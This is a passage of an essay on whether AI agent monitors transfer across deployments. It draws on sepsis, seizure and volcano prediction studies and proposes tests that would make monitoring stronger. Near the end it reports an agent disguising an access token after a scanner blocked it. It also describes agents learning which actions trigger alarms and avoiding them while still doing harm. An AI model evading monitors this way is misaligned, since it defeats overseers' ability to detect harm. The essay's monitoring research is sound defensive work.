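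Researchers are still trying to build a single model that works for all patients. *Physics-informed graph neural networks*, a 2026 paper on robust cross-patient epileptic seizure prediction, is one attempt. Its introduction still emphasizes how much patients differ and the need for methods that adapt to each one. That would suit a shared model with some adjustment for each patient, much like partial pooling.

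### A sepsis alarm for hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that gives each patient a regularly updated risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The data came from three healthcare organisations, so most hospitals were using a pooled detector that had never been fitted to their own patients.

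Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63, which they call substantially worse than Epic's own figures. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* adds that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. So an alert raised a patient's probability of sepsis only from 7% to 12%.

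Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses better. That is true, but the model was already missing 67% of cases and would miss more at a higher threshold.

Some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from a change in the labels rather than a failure to transfer. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used a clinical definition of when it began. A change in labels may also explain some of the gap between AgentDrift and AgentDojo.

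### Alarms after the doctor already knows

When the scores are taken can matter even more than which hospital they come from. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested Epic's model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They used each patient's highest score up to a cutoff in the stay, and varied only the cutoff.

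| Scores that count | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered at least one of the signs of treatment (antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test) before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The alarm would then be correct, but the doctor would learn nothing new from it.

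In the bottom row, precision is almost the same as the share of patients with sepsis, so before treatment began, a patient who triggered an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as one picked at random.

Kamran and colleagues may slightly understate the model's performance, however. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, and treatment usually began even earlier. Patients without sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours, and their highest score seems to have come from the whole stay. A patient watched for 86 hours has many more chances to produce one high score than a patient watched for less than five, so run length distorts the comparison again, this time by making the detector look worse.

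The study includes a partial check on this, using a simple comparison model based on vital signs and patient history but not clinicians' orders. When the researchers excluded scores after treatment began, the comparison model fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Since the comparison model did not use orders, more than half of the drop in Epic's model may come from having less time and data. The rest is consistent with dependence on what clinicians had already noticed. The practical conclusion still holds, because neither model could predict sepsis at that stage.

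*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC of Epic's first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations. Kamran and colleagues got an even wider range, from 0.47 to 0.87, at a single hospital with a single group of patients, so the variation across outside evaluations doesn't by itself show that detectors fail to transfer between hospitals. Before blaming a new deployment for a poor result, a developer should check that both tests used the same cut-off.

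Even the definition of onset is disputed. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis. A model could warn three hours before that point and still be four hours behind the clinicians.

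### Fitting the sepsis model to each hospital

Epic released a second model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in real use at four health systems that had all tuned it first. They excluded scores recorded after a patient met the criteria for sepsis. For the last three rows of the table, they set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases.

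| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model outperformed the old one on the same patients at every site. The old model's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign of treatment, the new model's AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, its first alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician's first relevant order.

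Local tuning may have caused much of this improvement, but the study can't confirm it. Epic also replaced the simple regression with a more flexible model and tried to fix the faults that outside researchers had found. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that because every site tuned the new model, nobody knows how an untuned copy would have performed.

The thresholds are better evidence for local fitting. Even after tuning, the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%, perhaps far fewer. Precision also depended on how common sepsis was. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but lower precision than Oregon or Emory, because so few of its patients had sepsis.

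Local tuning also can't make up for missing data. The model needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, and the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the AUROC doesn't show how the model performs for those patients.

### Volcanoes with little data

The case for fitting forecasting methods to each volcano seems strong. According to *Tracking volcanic explosions using Shannon entropy at Volcán de Colima*, each volcano is a different system with its own sources and eruptive behaviour, and there is no truly universal way to approach the activity that precedes an eruption.

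A detector fitted to one volcano can work reasonably well. Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions*, trained a model on ground vibrations at Whakaari, a New Zealand volcano where an eruption killed visitors in 2019. They tested the model on each of five eruptions after leaving that eruption out of the training data. The model could have warned of four of them, including the 2019 eruption at least four hours ahead. But most volcanoes don't have five recorded eruptions to train a model on.

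*Seismic precursors to the Whakaari 2019 phreatic eruption are transferable* examined whether Whakaari's precursors appear elsewhere. The researchers took the pattern before one eruption as a template, measured how closely the rest of the record matched it, and tested whether the match was unusually close before other eruptions. They repeated this with templates from quiet periods for comparison. The eruption templates identified other eruptions at Whakaari much better than the quiet ones did, and the researchers conclude that the precursors also transfer to other volcanoes.

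*Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between volcanoes on a much larger scale, with 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes and about 73 years of recordings in total. The researchers divided the recordings into 48-hour windows and calculated more than 700 features of each, such as averages, trends and rhythms. They kept the features that differed reliably between the two days before an eruption and other times, and trained a set of decision trees on them. For each volcano in turn, they left all its data out of feature selection and training, then tested the resulting model on it.

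The table compares this pooled model with models fitted to a single volcano and with a simple alarm based on vibration strength. Rising magma drives magmatic eruptions, and steam drives phreatic ones.

| Tested on | AUROC, fitted to that volcano | AUROC, pooled from other volcanoes | AUROC, vibration strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Bezymianny (Russia) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
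| Copahue (Chile and Argentina) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 9 magmatic volcanoes | – | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 6 phreatic volcanoes | – | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| All 24 volcanoes | – | 0.80 | 0.58 |

On the three volcanoes with enough eruptions for a comparison, the pooled model did about as well as the local ones. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that detectors don't transfer. It doesn't show that local knowledge is useless, because the local models had very few eruptions to learn from. Only 3 of the 24 volcanoes had more than three eruptions. With 50 eruptions each, the local models might well have done better than the pooled one.

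Models trained on only one or two other volcanoes had AUROCs between about 0.35 and 0.65, so some were worse than guessing. Performance improved with more volcanoes and levelled off at around 0.8 with roughly eight to twelve. The agent detectors that fell to chance on AgentDojo had learned from a single dataset, which is more like training on one volcano. Fomin's prompt classifiers learned from many datasets and lost much less performance on datasets left out of training. A detector trained on a dozen varied deployments might therefore transfer much better than the company's coding-agent detector would, but nobody has yet tested this on agents.

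### The local baseline inside the pooled model

The pooled model still uses a baseline for each volcano. Before calculating any features, Ardid and colleagues rescale each volcano's signals by their usual level and spread, because some instruments are much closer to the crater than others. The model therefore responds to vibrations that are unusual for the volcano being monitored, but it learns what such changes mean from eruptions at other volcanoes.

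The rescaling needs a recording of the volcano, but the recording need not include an eruption. The model completely missed the 2011 eruption of Cordón Caulle in Chile, where the record began only 20 days beforehand. Ardid and colleagues suggest that this was too short to establish a baseline, but they also note that the instrument was 10 km from the crater and that the volcano's precursors may have been different.

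The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers calculated each volcano's usual level from its entire record, including data from after the eruption. They checked that leaving out the data just before eruptions made no visible difference, but the calculation still included years of later quiet recordings, which an observatory at a newly monitored volcano wouldn't have. The study lacked data on eruptions more than on quiet periods, much as the company lacks dangerous runs more than harmless ones.

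This suggests that the company could train one detector on dangerous episodes from many deployments and measure only normal levels in each new deployment. For example, it could record how many denied calls the bank assistant usually makes, then give the shared detector the deviation from that level instead of the raw count. This is a stronger correction than recalibrating a threshold.

### Where the pooled volcano model goes wrong

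A local model would still work better for some volcanoes. At Copahue, the pooled model's score stayed high between eruptions only weeks apart, while the local model's did not. Ardid and colleagues suspect that Copahue's eruptions were minor compared with those in the training data. At Ontake in Japan, the score rose before the 2014 eruption but was also high for long periods without one. At Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, the model gave no clear signal before lava first broke through a fissure in 2010, but it responded better to the explosive eruptions that followed. It was trained on explosive eruptions, so, like Kumar's deception probes, it was weakest on a different kind of event.

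An AUROC of 0.8 is also far too low for an automatic alarm. The two-day periods before the 41 eruptions add up to 82 days, or 0.3% of the 73 years. If the scores for pre-eruption and quiet periods followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raised an alarm during half of the pre-eruption time would also raise one during about 12% of quiet time, or about 43 days a year at each volcano. Only about 1.3% of the time under alarm would fall in the two days before an eruption. Ardid and colleagues say it would be premature to call the model ready for operational use, and they see it as a supplement to other monitoring.

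### Where AI systems are easier to study

A developer can run experiments that are impossible in medicine or volcanology, because it can save an agent's environment at a given step and restart from there many times. To test whether searching for passwords is a precursor, the company could restart the coding agent 100 times just after such a search and 100 times from similar points without one, then compare how often each group later had a dangerous episode. It could also delete the refusal that preceded the search and see whether the agent still searched for passwords. These experiments work only if the company can restore the environment exactly and keep it isolated.

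AI developers can also collect examples faster than volcano researchers can. Ardid and colleagues needed 73 years of recordings to get 41 eruptions. At 50 runs a day, with 0.5% of them dangerous, the company would have 41 episodes in less than six months. A large developer could collect that many in a few days, even if its episodes were much rarer.

But a thousand copies of one agent share the same weights, instructions and tools, so their combined record is closer to a very long record from one volcano than to records from a thousand volcanoes. The pooled volcano model improved because the researchers added different volcanoes, and more years of data from Whakaari would not have produced the same improvement.

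Developers could easily apply Kamran and colleagues' test to agents. A trace often shows that another control has already responded to a problem, for example when a scanner blocks a call or a user tells the agent to stop. A monitor trained on such traces can score well by detecting these responses. The developer should therefore also report the monitor's performance using only scores from before the first such response, and should cut off harmless runs at comparable steps to avoid the handicap in the sepsis study.

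### Where the comparison breaks down

AI systems can change much faster than brains or volcanoes. The seizure forecasts drew on trial data from 2004 to 2018, and the volcano model on decades of recordings. These records were useful because each patient and volcano remained the same system throughout. An agent that receives a new model every week may never have the months of stable history needed to identify a four-week cycle. The volcano approach is less affected, because a week of harmless runs can update the local baseline while the shared detector stays the same. However, the detector may fail on a new model, as Sanna's backdoor detectors did.

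The larger difference is that an agent, unlike magma, may change its behaviour in response to the monitor. The long-running OpenAI model, for example, disguised an access token after a scanner blocked it. An agent that learned which actions set off an alarm could avoid them and still do the harm. The monitor's recall in earlier tests would then poorly predict its recall in use.

Medicine has a milder version of this problem, because clinicians respond to alerts. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a body-fluid culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient might then count as a case the model had predicted. Wong and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new model was introduced, and the hospitals had already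 been using alerts from the old one, so the inflation was probably modest.

A monitor that stops agents would distort its own record in the opposite direction, because preventing the predicted behaviour would make correct warnings look like false alarms. The seizure trial largely avoided this problem because it first recorded without giving warnings, and the red warning light it used later did not itself stop seizures.

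The medical and volcanic results can't show how much an agent would adapt to being monitored, so they are probably most useful for agents that aren't trying to avoid detection. That still includes many cases, since the agents in July discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. The company could measure adaptation by giving the same tasks to two groups of agents, telling only one group about the monitor, and having people review a random sample of runs from both. If the informed agents triggered fewer alarms but caused just as much harm, the monitor's earlier results would no longer be reliable.
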